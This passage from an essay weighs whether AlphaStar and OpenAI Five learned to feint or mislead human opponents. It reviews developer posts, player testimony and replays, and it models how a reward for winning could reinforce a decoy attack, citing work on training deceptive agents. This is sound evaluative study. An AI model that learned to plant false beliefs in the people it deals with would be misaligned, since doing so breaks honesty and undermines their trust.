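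A move that reliably helps the player is not necessarily a feint. Hespanha distinguishes two ways a move can help in a game with hidden information. It can improve the player's actual position, or it can make the opponent believe something false and act on it. A detachment at A might help in the first way. If it is strong enough to destroy an unguarded base, the defender has to keep soldiers there even after discovering that the main army is at B. Such a detachment does more than make the attacker unpredictable, but it is a feint only if the defender also misreads it.

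## What is on record about AlphaStar's games

If AlphaStar led its opponents to defend the wrong place, its developers, the commentators on its games, or the players it faced could have reported it at the time. The players, TLO and MaNa, are the most valuable witnesses because only they knew where they had expected an attack.

### What the developers described

In its January 2019 post, DeepMind describes how strategies changed over the 14 days of the first league. Early on, the agents favoured very quick attacks with Photon Cannons (gun towers that a player can build beside the enemy's base) or Dark Templars (invisible soldiers). Later agents dropped these risky attacks. Some put more workers in a base than players normally do, and others sacrificed two Oracles, light aircraft that are good at killing workers, to disrupt the opponent's economy.

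Of these strategies, the Oracle raid comes closest to a feint. A raid on workers can draw the defending army home and leave another base open, and sacrificing two aircraft for that purpose may well be a feint. But DeepMind gives the disruption itself as the purpose and doesn't mention a second attack, so by its account the agent traded two aircraft for economic damage. DeepMind also doesn't connect the raid to a particular match.

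DeepMind does not report a feint in either of its 2019 posts, and Vinyals and colleagues do not mention one in the main text of their *Nature* paper. This is some evidence that DeepMind did not see one, since it was telling the public what its agents had discovered and a feint would have made a more interesting example than extra workers.

The absence of reported feints is weak evidence that AlphaStar never used them. Vinyals and colleagues mostly report ratings, win rates and the average number of each unit the agents built, none of which would reveal a feint. For example, the unit count is the same whether an agent sends ten Stalkers north as a decoy or to attack. To find a feint, the developers would have had to notice it while watching a game.

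Oriol Vinyals, a lead researcher on the project, said in an April 2019 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Oriol Vinyals*) that AlphaStar sometimes used what players call "cheese", a risky opening that usually loses if the opponent finds out in time. For example, a player might hide buildings near the enemy's base, or hide the building that produces invisible units so that the enemy has no way to detect them when they arrive. Vinyals said many agents in the league developed such strategies, and two of the ten that beat TLO and MaNa used them.

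This is the best evidence from a developer that AlphaStar exploited what its opponents could not see, though most of it shows concealment rather than misdirection. Vinyals pointed out that any human player whose scout finds no buildings in the enemy's base knows that something is wrong. The player may rush to build defenders or block the entrance to their own base with workers. They don't know where the missing buildings are, but they haven't come to believe anything false.

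Hiding a single building is closer to misdirection. If a scout sees an ordinary base while the one building that would reveal the plan is in a far corner of the map, the scouting player may wrongly become more confident that no invisible units are coming. This would still not be a feint, because nothing suggested an attack in a particular place. Vinyals did not separate the two kinds of hiding when he counted the agents, so his remark doesn't show that either agent misled anyone in this way.

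He also described attacks that depend on timing. A player can plan to have ten well-chosen units and an upgrade ready at exactly four and a half minutes, when an opponent who has invested in the economy has few defenders. The attack succeeds unless the opponent works out what is happening. Here too, the attacker benefits from the opponent's ignorance and does not need to mislead them.

Hiding things may have worked less well against AlphaStar than against people. Human players have to notice a faint shimmer on the screen to detect an invisible unit. Vinyals said that AlphaStar's data immediately showed where an invisible unit was, although AlphaStar still could not attack it without a detector.

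Fridman asked whether training rewarded AlphaStar for having accurate beliefs about its opponent. Vinyals said it did not, and that any such beliefs were implicit in the network. DeepMind could have trained AlphaStar to predict what was on the other side of the map, but did not. The developers therefore had no direct measure of what an agent expected its opponent to do or believe.

Play may have become more varied after the matches against TLO and MaNa. Rock Paper Shotgun's article on the later version, *We spoke to Google about their AI*, quotes someone who saw the agents' strategies become more diverse when DeepMind restricted their speed. Before then, the agents often favoured a single type of unit and won with one perfectly executed attack. This suggests that the early agents had less need to mislead opponents than the later ones, since they could win battles head-on, but the speaker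 does not mention deception.

### What TLO and MaNa said

DeepMind published statements from both players in January. TLO was surprised by the agent's strength. He said it "takes well-known strategies and turns them on their head" and that it used strategies he had never thought of. MaNa was impressed that it made advanced moves, used different strategies in almost every game, and played in a more human style than he had expected.

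Neither of them says in these statements that he expected an attack in one place and met it in another. The agents' actions surprised them, but that is different from being misled about what the agents would do next. For example, the agents sometimes attacked up a ramp into a well-defended base, which professionals generally consider a bad idea. Such an attack could surprise a defender who knew exactly where it was coming.

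On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Vinyals gave a similar account of the players' difficulty. He said they had not known what to expect, and that their prior assumptions were "a bit off" because they were facing what they liked to call an alien brain. This fits the sceptical view well.

In his other comment in January, MaNa said he had realised how much his own play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. Professionals often make threats, some of them feints, to get the opponent to overreact. MaNa seems to have found that AlphaStar did not react as people do. If so, his comment is better evidence that a human's usual tricks failed against AlphaStar than that AlphaStar had tricks of its own.

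DeepMind chose these quotations for its own announcement, and the players were not entirely independent. TLO later helped design the limits on AlphaStar's speed and co-wrote the *Nature* paper, and DeepMind also thanks MaNa for his advice. This is a reason to discount some of the praise, but it probably does not explain why feints are missing from it, since a professional's saying that the program had fooled him would also have been praise.

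TLO's October statement is more relevant to feints, although he does not mention them. DeepMind quotes him as saying that AlphaStar is very skilled at assessing its position and "knows exactly when to engage or disengage with its opponent". This supports the explanation that when AlphaStar's army approaches one base, turns back and attacks another, it is avoiding a fight it has recognised it would lose, rather than feinting.

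In the same post, a third professional, Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, called AlphaStar's play "unimaginably unusual" and said it raised the question of how much of StarCraft the professionals had really explored. MaNa also liked that the agent had developed strategies different from those of human players, but said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. Both comments are about an unfamiliar style and are compatible with the sceptical view.

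### The attack from three sides

The most striking game was MaNa's fourth. DeepMind showed it on 24 January in a public broadcast presented by the StarCraft commentators Dan "Artosis" Stemkoski and Kevin "RotterdaM" van der Kooi. Vice's *DeepMind's 'StarCraft' Victory Was as Worrying as It Was Impressive* describes the game and how people reacted to it.

AlphaStar built a huge army of Stalkers, which can teleport a short distance. MaNa built many Immortals, heavy walking machines that normally do well against Stalkers. He held off AlphaStar's first attack and marched out to counterattack. AlphaStar then split its Stalkers into groups and surrounded him. It moved them in and out of firing range on three sides at once and teleported the damaged ones to safety, and MaNa lost his Immortals.

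RotterdaM, a very good Protoss player, had not been convinced by AlphaStar's win in the first game against MaNa. Later he pointed out that AlphaStar had Stalkers to the upper left, upper right and south, and said that controlling them all was technically impossible. "What we saw there, that's not human," he said. MaNa said he had about eight Immortals and complained that no human opponent would have handled the Stalkers so well.

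Both men were talking about control. Attacking an army from several sides is called flanking, and it works even when the defender can see every attacker. Soldiers who turn to face one group expose themselves to another, and they cannot retreat without running into a third. MaNa knew that he was fighting Stalkers and had built the right units to fight them. But he wrongly assumed, from playing people, that nobody could control Stalkers that well, and AlphaStar did not have to do anything to make him believe it.

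A flanking attack can include a feint. One group of Stalkers might have shown itself first to make the Immortals turn towards it, while the other two groups waited in the fog. Neither MaNa's comments nor RotterdaM's describe anything like this. If MaNa had said that he turned to meet what he took for the whole army, that would be good evidence of misdirection.

A simpler explanation for AlphaStar's success in this battle is that it could make many precise moves in a short time, so it didn't need to misdirect its opponent. In its January post, DeepMind gave AlphaStar's average speed as around 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa, and argued that it had won through better decisions, not faster clicking. Five days later, the company clarified that AlphaStar's effective speed was sometimes higher than either player's in short bursts. Vinyals told players online that the limit had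 allowed up to 600 actions per minute over five seconds, or 50 actions. He later conceded to Fridman that the limit was probably a bit too high.

Vice also warns that it is hard to tell from AlphaStar's actions why it took them. It might give useless movement orders because it had picked up the habit from human games, or do something new because other agents had trouble defending against it. Vinyals told Fridman that people often click on the same destination several times in a row, perhaps five times in two seconds, when once would be enough, and that AlphaStar copied this.

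Repeated clicks of this kind don't mislead an opponent, because the soldiers go to the same place anyway. But they support the sceptics' suspicion that some habits with no obvious use remained after training.

### How MaNa distracted AlphaStar

The clearest diversion in these accounts was by MaNa, in the live game he won. He loaded two Immortals into a Warp Prism, a transport aircraft, and flew them into AlphaStar's main base. When AlphaStar's army came back to defend, he picked up the Immortals and flew away, then returned once the army had left. While AlphaStar kept bringing its Stalkers home and sending them out again, MaNa built an army of Immortals strong enough to win.

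Viewers who reviewed the game were struck by how badly AlphaStar responded. A single Phoenix, a fighter aircraft, could have shot down the Warp Prism transport. AlphaStar instead chased it with three Oracles, which cannot fire at aircraft. It also failed to split up its Stalkers when it had the Warp Prism cornered. One viewer thought AlphaStar had been close to winning after its early raids, with a much higher income and a more valuable army than MaNa, which would mean the distraction changed the result.

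But even this game is not a clear case of deception. The Immortals were in AlphaStar's base and would have destroyed it if left alone. AlphaStar was right to respond there, but its mistake was to keep responding with a large army. MaNa tied down that army with two units, which is a diversion in the ordinary sense. It would count as misdirection only if it had also led AlphaStar to predict something false, such as a larger attack on the same base.

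If AlphaStar had won a game this way, with MaNa rushing home to deal with a transport in his base while AlphaStar's main army won elsewhere, people would probably call it a feint, and they might be right. As with any double attack, they would still need to know whether MaNa had misjudged the threat or had only been too slow to deal with it.

The game is also limited evidence about AlphaStar in general, because MaNa faced the briefly trained prototype that used a camera interface. A different agent might have built the Phoenix.

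### Complaints about the later version

In the summer of 2019, while the later version was playing anonymously on the official server, StarCraft followers learned to recognise its accounts and analysed its games. Many were impressed by how well it controlled its units, but less so by its strategy. They complained that it seldom scouted, did not adjust to its opponent, and rarely switched to a different kind of army mid-game.

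In one game, AlphaStar, playing Terran, surrounded its own new soldiers with buildings, trapping them. Terran players can lift these buildings into the air and move them, but AlphaStar destroyed one instead, then started to rebuild it before the soldiers had left.

Another complaint was that AlphaStar relied on early attacks when it played Zerg. Anyone who expected these attacks could easily stop them. This counts against both views of AlphaStar, because an agent that keeps making the same attack does little to mislead people and isn't very unpredictable. It may have seemed unpredictable only to people who had not played it before.

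Some of the developers' own statements support these complaints. Vinyals told Fridman that the earlier agents' games had weaknesses, and gave the example that AlphaStar may not have scouted. Vinyals and colleagues write that their tests on the official server did not directly measure whether people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Most of its opponents had no chance to do so. The final version still outranked almost all the human players on that server.

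AlphaStar was easy to mislead, but it may still have been able to mislead its opponents. It could have learned a sequence of moves that tended to draw defenders out of position without learning how to respond when an opponent used the same sequence against it.

The complaint about scouting can support a better argument, that AlphaStar may have had little reason to learn feints. A feint only works on an opponent who notices it and responds. AlphaStar learned by playing other agents, and if those agents rarely scouted, a feint such as a half-built aircraft factory would usually have been wasted on them.

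This argument is weaker for troop movements, which are what people usually mean when they say that AlphaStar feinted. An agent can see an army outside its own base without scouting, because its buildings give it vision of the area. At least one agent also reacted very strongly to a threat at home in the live game, so distraction could have been a good way to beat opponents like that. But an agent that had often faced this kind of raid in training should have learned to shoot the transport down. The agent in the live game failed to do so, which suggests that other agents seldom used this particular distraction.

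### How good the evidence is

Readers can check many of these accounts in the replays of all eleven games against TLO and MaNa, which DeepMind released with its January post. For the second game against MaNa, DeepMind also published a visualisation that shows the agent's inputs, some of the actions it was considering and the result it predicted, alongside MaNa's own view. The actions include where to click and what to build, so they could show that the agent was considering two places to send its army, but not whether it had planned a whole attack in advance.

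DeepMind released the replays from the official server in October. These are potentially more useful because the final version played 30 games with each race, so a viewer can check whether the same policy repeats a manoeuvre. DeepMind also tested an agent from partway through training and one that had only imitated people, so a viewer could compare how often each appeared to feint.

The table separates claims that can be settled by watching a replay from those that depend on testimony or inference. "Missing" means none of the accounts discussed here contains the evidence.

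| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar attacked MaNa's army from three sides | Released replay; comments by MaNa and RotterdaM | Direct |
| MaNa repeatedly drew AlphaStar's army home with a transport | Released replay; viewers' descriptions | Direct |
| Two of the ten agents used "cheese" | Vinyals on the Lex Fridman Podcast, without naming the games | Testimonial |
| AlphaStar copied feints from people | It trained on a large number of human games | Inferred |
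| AlphaStar pretended to attack one place and then attacked another | No game or moment identified | Missing |
| TLO or MaNa defended the wrong place because of a feint | No statement to that effect from either player | Missing |

A missing entry does not mean that AlphaStar never feinted, since the replays may contain a feint that these accounts don't mention. But Park and colleagues' claim that AlphaStar learned to feint needs support in the last two rows. One named game, with the time at which the defending army left for the wrong base, would be a start.

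## What is on record about OpenAI Five's games

OpenAI itself raised the subject of deception in August 2017, when it announced a program that had beaten leading professionals at one-against-one Dota 2. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) describes a game with hidden information in which agents must learn to "plan, attack, trick, and deceive their opponents". This describes what playing Dota well requires, and OpenAI did not present it as a measured result. It claimed less for the bot, saying it had learned to predict where other players would move, improvise in unfamiliar situations and influence the other player's allied units. Those units are presumably the computer-controlled creeps, so even this last skill does not involve fooling a person.

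The bot was a different program from OpenAI Five and controlled one hero against a single opponent. OpenAI Five started from random parameters the following year, so it inherited none of the bot's learned behavior. The bot's play is evidence of what self-play can produce in Dota, but not of how OpenAI Five played.

### The 2017 bot's fakes and baits

In the bot's best-known match, against the former world champion Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, both sides played Shadow Fiend, a hero whose main spell, the raze, damages a patch of ground in front of him after a short wind-up. The player can cancel the spell during the wind-up. Engadget's *AI beats top 'Dota 2' players in one-on-one matches* (2017) credits the bot with "raze faking", which means starting the animation and then cancelling it so that the enemy dodges an attack that never comes. This would be misdirection, since the animation makes the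 enemy more confident that a spell is coming.

But Engadget does not name a game in which this happened, or explain how anyone told a fake from a spell the bot called off. A bot that cancels a raze because the target has stepped out of range produces the same animation as a fake. Digital Trends, describing a video from OpenAI, lists "raze dodging" among the bot's tactics, but that is a different skill. Mineski's *TI7* (2017) reports that the bot cancelled animations as a professional would, though players also cancel animations just to move again sooner. OpenAI does not mention fake razes in either of the posts it published that month.

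OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), published five days after the announcement, describes a better-documented case. On the Wednesday of the tournament week, the team tested its newest version and saw it lose a lot of health in the first wave of creeps. They considered going back to an older version, but noticed that the new one played superbly afterwards and concluded that it was baiting other bots into attacking too aggressively. After more self-play, the bot learned to counter the bait, and the problem went away.

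A bait is misdirection if it makes the opponent think an attack is safer than it is. The developers reported when the behaviour appeared, at what stage of the game, how the opponents responded and what ended it. They did not publish win rates with and without the bait, so readers have to trust their interpretation. The opponents were other bots. The professional Artour "Arteezy" Babaev was due to play at four that afternoon, so the team used Monday's version for the first wave and the new one for the rest of the game. They finished joining the two twenty minutes before he arrived, and he never faced the bait.

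Two days later, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told the audience at the Dendi match that the bot had "learned to bait and learned to exploit other people who bait", according to Upcomer's *Elon Musk's OpenAI bot beats top Dota 2 players*. He gave no example, but his description fits what happened on Wednesday.

Another of the bot's habits looked like concealment. Syed "SumaiL" Hassan, one of the best one-against-one players, noticed that the bot cast razes from outside its enemy's vision. The developers traced this to a rule they had not known about. An item called the magic wand gains a charge, which its owner can use to heal, when an enemy casts a spell in view, but not when the spell is cast from out of sight. The bot would benefit even if its opponent knew where it was standing, so the habit is not evidence that it learned to exploit an opponent's ignorance.

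People also baited the bot. The professional Per "Pajkatt" Olsson beat Monday's version by buying a magic wand unusually early, tempting the bot into a fight and then healing himself. OpenAI explained that the bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but had never played against anyone with an early wand. Another player tried to distract the bot with a rush of couriers, the units that deliver items, but failed.

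### What the rules allowed

The rules of each match determined which kinds of hiding were possible for OpenAI Five. Some items and abilities make a single hero invisible, and an item called Smoke of Deceit hides a whole group while it moves. Vision wards are objects that players place on the map to see into the surrounding fog. Illusions are false copies of a hero.

| Matches | Invisibility | Smoke of Deceit | Vision wards | Illusion items |
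|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018, against employees and amateurs | Banned | Banned, as a form of invisibility | Banned | Banned |
| 5 August 2018, benchmark | Allowed | Allowed, by inference | Allowed | Banned |
| 22–23 August 2018, The International | Allowed | Allowed, by inference | Allowed | Banned |
| 13 April 2019, OG | Allowed | Allowed, by inference | Allowed | Banned |

Rock Paper Shotgun's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bots sets their sights on the big leagues* lists the June bans. Before the August benchmark, OpenAI lifted the ban on wards and the ban on invisibility, which had covered both consumable and permanent items. Smoke is a consumable that makes heroes invisible, so it presumably became legal at the same time. Berner and colleagues also do not list it among the items OpenAI removed from the final version. In The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport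 pros*, Filip Wolski of OpenAI said the settings for the OG match were almost identical to those at The International.

The June matches therefore provide little evidence about concealment. OpenAI reported that the program set up successful *ganks*, in which heroes move around the map to ambush an enemy who has strayed too far forward. The attackers normally need to stay out of sight, but in June their victims could not place wards to watch the approaches, so hiding was easier than in an ordinary game. The August rules still banned Scan, which tells a team whether enemy heroes are in a chosen patch of fog, and this ban would also have made hiding easier.

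It isn't clear that OpenAI Five used Smoke even when the rules allowed it. Berner and colleagues write that the item-buying script kept each hero supplied with certain consumables and stopped buying them after a certain time, but they do not name the consumables. From October 2018, the program's inputs included how many Smokes the shop had in stock. This suggests that OpenAI thought Smoke might matter, but it doesn't show that any hero carried one. If the script never bought Smoke, the program could not have learned to move a group under its cover.

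The ban on illusions applied to both sides, so the matches cannot show whether OpenAI Five would have used decoys well or fallen for them. Ben "Merlini" Wu, who played in the August benchmark, thought the ban helped the program, which never had to guess whether a hero was real before casting spells on it. He and his teammates had assumed OpenAI feared the program would be fooled. According to PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* (2018), they later learned that OpenAI was worried for the human players, because the program might control many units at once with inhuman precision.

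The August benchmark has another weakness as evidence, because the program played it with some inputs that OpenAI removed on 18 August, before The International. In their list of changes, Berner and colleagues call these inputs "cheating" observations (the quotation marks are theirs) without specifying them. If the inputs revealed anything that the fog should have hidden, the benchmark was a poor test of whether people could hide from the program.

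The Register reports that OpenAI Five could see the whole map when it played OG, but Berner and colleagues write that their interface to the game could not query anything in the fog. The program did have the advantage of taking in at once everything its team could see, and the reporter may have been thinking of that.

None of these restrictions prevented a fake push, in which some heroes threaten a tower to draw defenders while their teammates attack somewhere else. A fake push needs only heroes and two places worth attacking, which every version of OpenAI Five had, so the restrictions would not explain any lack of reports of fake pushes.

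### Invisible opponents and badly placed wards

OpenAI Five had trouble with hidden enemies in August 2018. PC Gamer reports that the human team escaped from fights several times by turning invisible, and that OpenAI Five did little to stop them. Much of this trouble probably arose because the program had trained under a ban on invisibility until shortly before. It learned by playing copies of itself, so it could practice well against invisible heroes only once those copies had learned to use invisibility well.

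OpenAI Five also placed wards in awkward spots where they were of little use, though an observer might suggest that they were meant to mislead the other team about where an attack was coming. OpenAI (2018) attributed similar behaviour earlier in training to the network's design. A single part of the network chose both where a hero should walk and where it should put a ward, so heroes often dropped wards in the direction they were already going. OpenAI split that part in two, but at The International the program still sometimes put numerous wards in questionable places, according to WIN.gg's *Dota 2 pros defeat advanced AI, save humanity*.

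By April 2019, OpenAI Five had trained for eight more months with invisibility in the game. In the first game, OG chose Riki, a hero who spends much of the game invisible. OpenAI Five estimated that this was the best choice available to OG at that point, and Berner and colleagues remark that people and the program play Riki very differently. OG still lost, so if the program still had this weakness, it was not enough to win OG the match.

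### What its opponents said

Before the August benchmark, David "MoonMeander" Tan predicted that nobody could beat OpenAI Five on mechanical skill, and that people would have to use the fog, items and abilities in unexpected ways. Afterwards, he and his teammates talked to PC Gamer mostly about the program's speed and boldness.

Merlini said he and his teammates had not expected OpenAI Five's heroes to dive so much, meaning to chase enemies who were protected by their own towers. One hero attacked him this way just as the first creeps arrived. The attack surprised him, but it happened in plain view, and most human players would consider it too risky. MoonMeander described being about to kill a hero when a courier delivered a healing item to it at exactly the right moment, and the hero used the item at once. This was superior execution, and knowing about it in advance would not have helped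 him much.

Ioannis "Fogged" Loucas came closest to describing hidden movement. He said that human teams stop to consider whether they are stronger, whereas OpenAI Five "would just instantly start attacking" and "wrap around behind you". Heroes who appear behind a player have probably crossed some fog to get there. But he did not identify a specific moment or suggest that the heroes in front were there to hold his attention. As with AlphaStar's Stalkers, an attack from two sides can succeed even against a player who sees all of it.

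The human observers' one false belief that day was that the two teams' heroes in the first game were evenly matched. OpenAI Five estimated its own chance of winning at 95 per cent, and it won in under 22 minutes. The observers had misjudged the heroes without any encouragement from the program.

The rules also help explain the constant pressure that people associated with OpenAI Five. In the benchmark, each hero had its own invulnerable courier. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that these couriers kept bringing healing items, so wounded heroes could keep attacking instead of retreating as they normally would. An experienced player might mistakenly keep expecting a pause, but the source of that error would be the unusual courier rule.

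OpenAI switched to the normal single courier shortly before The International, where the program lost both its games. OpenAI attributed paiN Gaming's win to the human players' high-level strategic pushes. According to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* (2018), both human teams also amused themselves by trapping the bots in situations they did not know how to escape. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that the program fought well but struggled with ganking. If so, its ambushes worked less well against professionals who could plant wards than they had in June, when its opponents were weaker and nobody could plant wards.

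In April 2019, OG's Johan "N0tail" Sundstein told The Register that he "thought we had game one for sure". OG was slightly ahead after 18 minutes, with 19 kills to 16. Around then, OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes in a row, gathered its own five in the middle lane and announced a 95 per cent chance of victory. OG lost the game, and N0tail said the team had still thought it could take the fight and needed to split the enemy heroes up. His account describes a team that underestimated its opponent's strength in battle, and he did not suggest that the program had made itself look weaker than it was.

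Observers of the OG games also remarked on early *buybacks*, in which a player pays gold to revive a dead hero immediately. Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team* lists these among the program's unconventional methods. A buyback surprises a team that expected to outnumber the enemy for a while after a kill, but any player knows that a dead hero may buy back. Irpan (2019), in *OpenAI Finals*, could not tell whether early buybacks were a good idea that professionals had overlooked or the bot was "just playing weird".

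The commentator Austin "Capitalist" Walsh, who had played in the August benchmark, called the program's approach "almost nonsensical". His remark supports the view that OpenAI Five was unpredictable.

N0tail expected OG to do better with more practice against the bot. Irpan reports that he told an interviewer OG would certainly win at least one of five more games, and would win very reliably if it could play fifty. N0tail later said that the bot had exploitable flaws in how it played around vision, meaning what each side can see. He may have meant that it hid badly, or that it was bad at guessing where hidden enemies were.

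The public games that month were not a good test of his forecast, because most teams played too few to learn much. Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams beat OpenAI Five at least once, winning 42 games in total. Berner and colleagues also note that the human players abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games the program won.

### Looking for a fake push

None of these accounts from OpenAI, its opponents or the press identifies a specific moment in a specific match when OpenAI Five baited an opponent, moved a hidden group into position or faked a push. As with AlphaStar, the released replays may contain unreported examples.

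The nearest thing to a fake push comes from the first game against OG. Two of OpenAI Five's heroes, Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden, attacked a tower in the bottom lane until OG's heroes chased them away. Creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later. This was probably a real attack that the program called off, though on a replay it could pass for an attempt to draw OG to the bottom lane. Berner and colleagues do not report an attack anywhere else at the time, and a prediction read from the network suggests that the two heroes were on course to destroy the tower until the defenders appeared.

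At another point in the same game, all of OpenAI Five's heroes attacked a tower in the middle lane, and a few of OG's heroes came to save it. Most of the attackers chased them a fair distance away, so if either team was diverted, it was OpenAI Five, but the tower still fell.

In June 2018, OpenAI reported that OpenAI Five repeatedly gave up its own safest lane to control the enemy's safest lane, which forced the fighting onto ground that was harder for the enemy to defend. This trade worked even if the enemy understood it, and professionals already considered it the standard approach.

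The program's preference for large group fights also left it less room for feints. A team that sends all five heroes down one lane has nobody left to attack elsewhere, unless someone teleports. The blogger Gwern, summarising the commentary on the first OG game, mentions constant intense pushes and excellent exploitation of mistakes. Opponents of a team like this often know where the attack is coming from but lose because they cannot stop it.

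Berner and colleagues report that the final version of OpenAI Five moved its heroes back and forth across the map much more often than human teams do. This might have misled an opponent who saw a hero in one lane and assumed it would stay there. But Berner and colleagues do not connect this habit to any mistake by an opponent.

OpenAI Five's opponents described their losses in more detail than TLO and MaNa did, but they mostly described aggression, coordination and timing. The record contains no more evidence of a feint by OpenAI Five than by AlphaStar. The evidence is stronger for the 2017 bot, because its developers described a specific bait that worked on other bots until those bots learned to counter it.

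## Whether training can produce a feint, and how one could be detected

The lack of reported feints would matter less if ordinary training were likely to produce them. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were both rewarded for winning, which can teach an agent to send soldiers to one base as a decoy. But the same training can produce moves that only look like feints in a replay.

### How a reward for winning can reinforce a feint

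Suppose an agent is about to attack base B and can first send a small detachment to base A. In this invented example, the agent wins 50 per cent of its games if it sends no detachment. If it sends one and the defender ignores it, the agent wins 46 per cent, because the detachment is missing from the real attack. If the defender's army moves to A, the agent wins 62 per cent.

Let *p* be the share of games in which the defender moves after seeing the detachment. The agent's win rate after sending one is then

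46(1 − *p*) + 62*p* = 46 + 16*p* per cent.

This is above 50 when *p* is above 0.25, so the detachment is worth sending if defenders respond to it more than a quarter of the time.

The training algorithm makes an action more likely if the games that follow go better than expected, and less likely if they go worse. Suppose the agent currently sends a detachment in one game in ten, and defenders respond half of the time. It wins 54 per cent of the games with a detachment and 50 per cent of the others, or 50.4 per cent overall. Sending a detachment therefore does 3.6 percentage points better than average, so it becomes more common. If defenders responded only one time in ten, the agent would win 47.6 per cent of the games with a detachment, and training would make detachments rarer.

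The update is the same whether the defender expects an attack at A or just marches towards any soldiers it sees, because this calculation does not include the defender's beliefs.

The detachment is a pure feint because the agent wins only 46 per cent of games when the opponent ignores it, so sending it lowers the agent's chance of winning unless the opponent responds. If the detachment killed so many workers that the agent won 53 per cent of games even when the opponent ignored it, training would reinforce it as a raid.

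A four-point difference in win rate can't be detected in a handful of games, but Vinyals and colleagues ran 16,000 matches at a time for each AlphaStar agent in training. If one in ten included a detachment, a single batch would contain 1,600 examples, and chance would typically shift the win rate in those matches by only about 1.25 points.

The benefit of a feint also comes late, perhaps minutes after the detachment sets out. AlphaStar's reward for winning did not shrink with time. OpenAI Five's did, but so slowly that a reward half a minute away kept about 96 per cent of its value. Berner and colleagues found that a trained agent improved further when they increased the weight it gave to rewards 6 to 12 minutes ahead. Delay alone was therefore unlikely to prevent either program from learning a feint.

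AlphaStar's value function also helped, because it received both players' observations during training. When a defending army left base B, the estimate of the attacker's chances could rise immediately, even if the attacker could not see the army leave. The agent could then get credit for the detachment long before the game ended. In one experiment, removing the opponent's observations from the value function cut the agent's average win rate from 82 to 22 per cent. However, DeepMind trained the value function to predict the game's result, not the defender's beliefs.

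Opponents learn as well, so *p* changes during training. Once they ignore most detachments, sending one no longer helps the agent. OpenAI described this in 2017, when its one-against-one bot learned to bait opponents and later versions learned to counter the bait. But defenders who ignore every detachment will sometimes ignore the first units of a real attack, so *p* need not fall to zero. It could settle near 0.25, where the agent does equally well with and without the feint.

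AlphaStar's league kept past players as opponents, including any that still fell for a feint, but its matchmaking favoured those that were hard to beat. Suppose half of the past players always respond to the detachment and half never do. An agent that always sends one beats the first group 62 per cent of the time and the second 46 per cent. Under the squared weighting described earlier, only about a third of its games against past players would be against the first group. That is more than the quarter needed to break even, so the feint would still help, but by less than if the league had chosen opponents evenly.

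Some researchers train agents to manipulate an observer's beliefs as well as to complete a task, which Chen and colleagues call deceptive reinforcement learning. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes an agent that Aitchison and colleagues built for games in which players have secret roles. Before acting, it calculates how each action would change the other team's beliefs about its role, and it favours actions that help it win while making a correct guess less likely. Neither AlphaStar nor OpenAI Five had an objective like this. If they feinted, it was because feinting won games or, in AlphaStar's case, because the human players it imitated did so.

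### Other causes of the same moves

Imitation is the most serious alternative explanation for AlphaStar's apparent feints. If the people it learned from often showed a few soldiers at one base before attacking another, a good imitator would do the same, even if the trick didn't work against other agents.

Reinforcement learning did not erase this influence, because AlphaStar was penalised throughout for departing from the imitation policy. If that policy sent a detachment in one situation out of ten, an agent that never did so would be penalised slightly. A copied feint could therefore survive even if it brought no benefit. In a smaller experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, agents that only started from the imitation policy reached a rating of 1,020, and adding the penalty raised this to 1,400.

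DeepMind also reset the main exploiters to the imitation policy each time it added a copy of them to the league, and gave league exploiters a one-in-four chance of the same reset when it added a copy of them. The main agents therefore kept meeting opponents that had recently played much like humans. These opponents might have used human feints, and might have responded to feints as people do.

Copying and reinforcement can work together. AlphaStar might have copied a feint from human games and then used it more often because it helped win games. In that case, training to win would have strengthened the feint, but AlphaStar would not have discovered it.

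OpenAI Five could not have copied a feint from human games, since it never trained on them. It did earn points for destroying towers, which gave it a reason to start many real attacks on them, and it would abandon some of these when defenders arrived. An apparent feint is more likely to be one of these abandoned attacks.

A feint and an abandoned attack may look the same in a replay, because they differ in what would have happened if the defenders had stayed away. In that case, an attacker who meant to take the position would have continued, but a feint would not have become a full attack there.

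Scouting can look like a feint because it also sends small groups towards enemy bases. A scout may turn back once it has seen the defenders, and the attack that follows may go elsewhere because of what it saw. In that case the attacker chooses a target based on where the defenders already are, whereas a feint causes the defenders to move.

The last possibility is chance, since both programs chose their actions partly at random. Chance matters more for AlphaStar because it could send a group of soldiers across the map with a single order. OpenAI Five chose a new action for each hero about 7.5 times a second, so a 30-second walk would take about 225 choices. One stray choice would not take a hero far unless later choices kept it moving the same way.

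A new feint would also begin by chance. Vinyals and colleagues thought an agent exploring at random was highly unlikely to discover how to build and use aircraft well, because this takes a precise sequence over thousands of steps. A feint can be much simpler, since an agent that already knows how to attack may need only two orders, one for the detachment and one for the main army.

### What researchers found inside OpenAI Five

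Examining an agent's network might show whether the agent had a different target all along. Berner and colleagues raise the problem of telling what an agent is aiming for, using the example of a hero near a tower. The hero may be following a plan to destroy the tower, or it may just be doing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds.

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for plans in the program's memory, a list of numbers that its network updates at every step. They trained small additional networks, called *hidden state decoders*, to predict future events from this list, including a hero reaching a part of the map, the team destroying a tower, and the enemy destroying one of the team's buildings.

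The decoder for an event had to output 1 just before the event happened and progressively smaller values at earlier moments. If *t* is the number of steps until the event, the target value was approximately

(1 − 1/900)^*t*.

At 7.5 steps a second, this gives a value of 0.78 at 30 seconds before a tower falls and 0.47 at 90 seconds. A high output means that the event is likely soon. Training used slices of play only 34 seconds long, so the team could not always see whether a tower eventually fell. When a slice ended before the outcome was known, they used the decoder's prediction at the end of the slice to fill in the earlier values.

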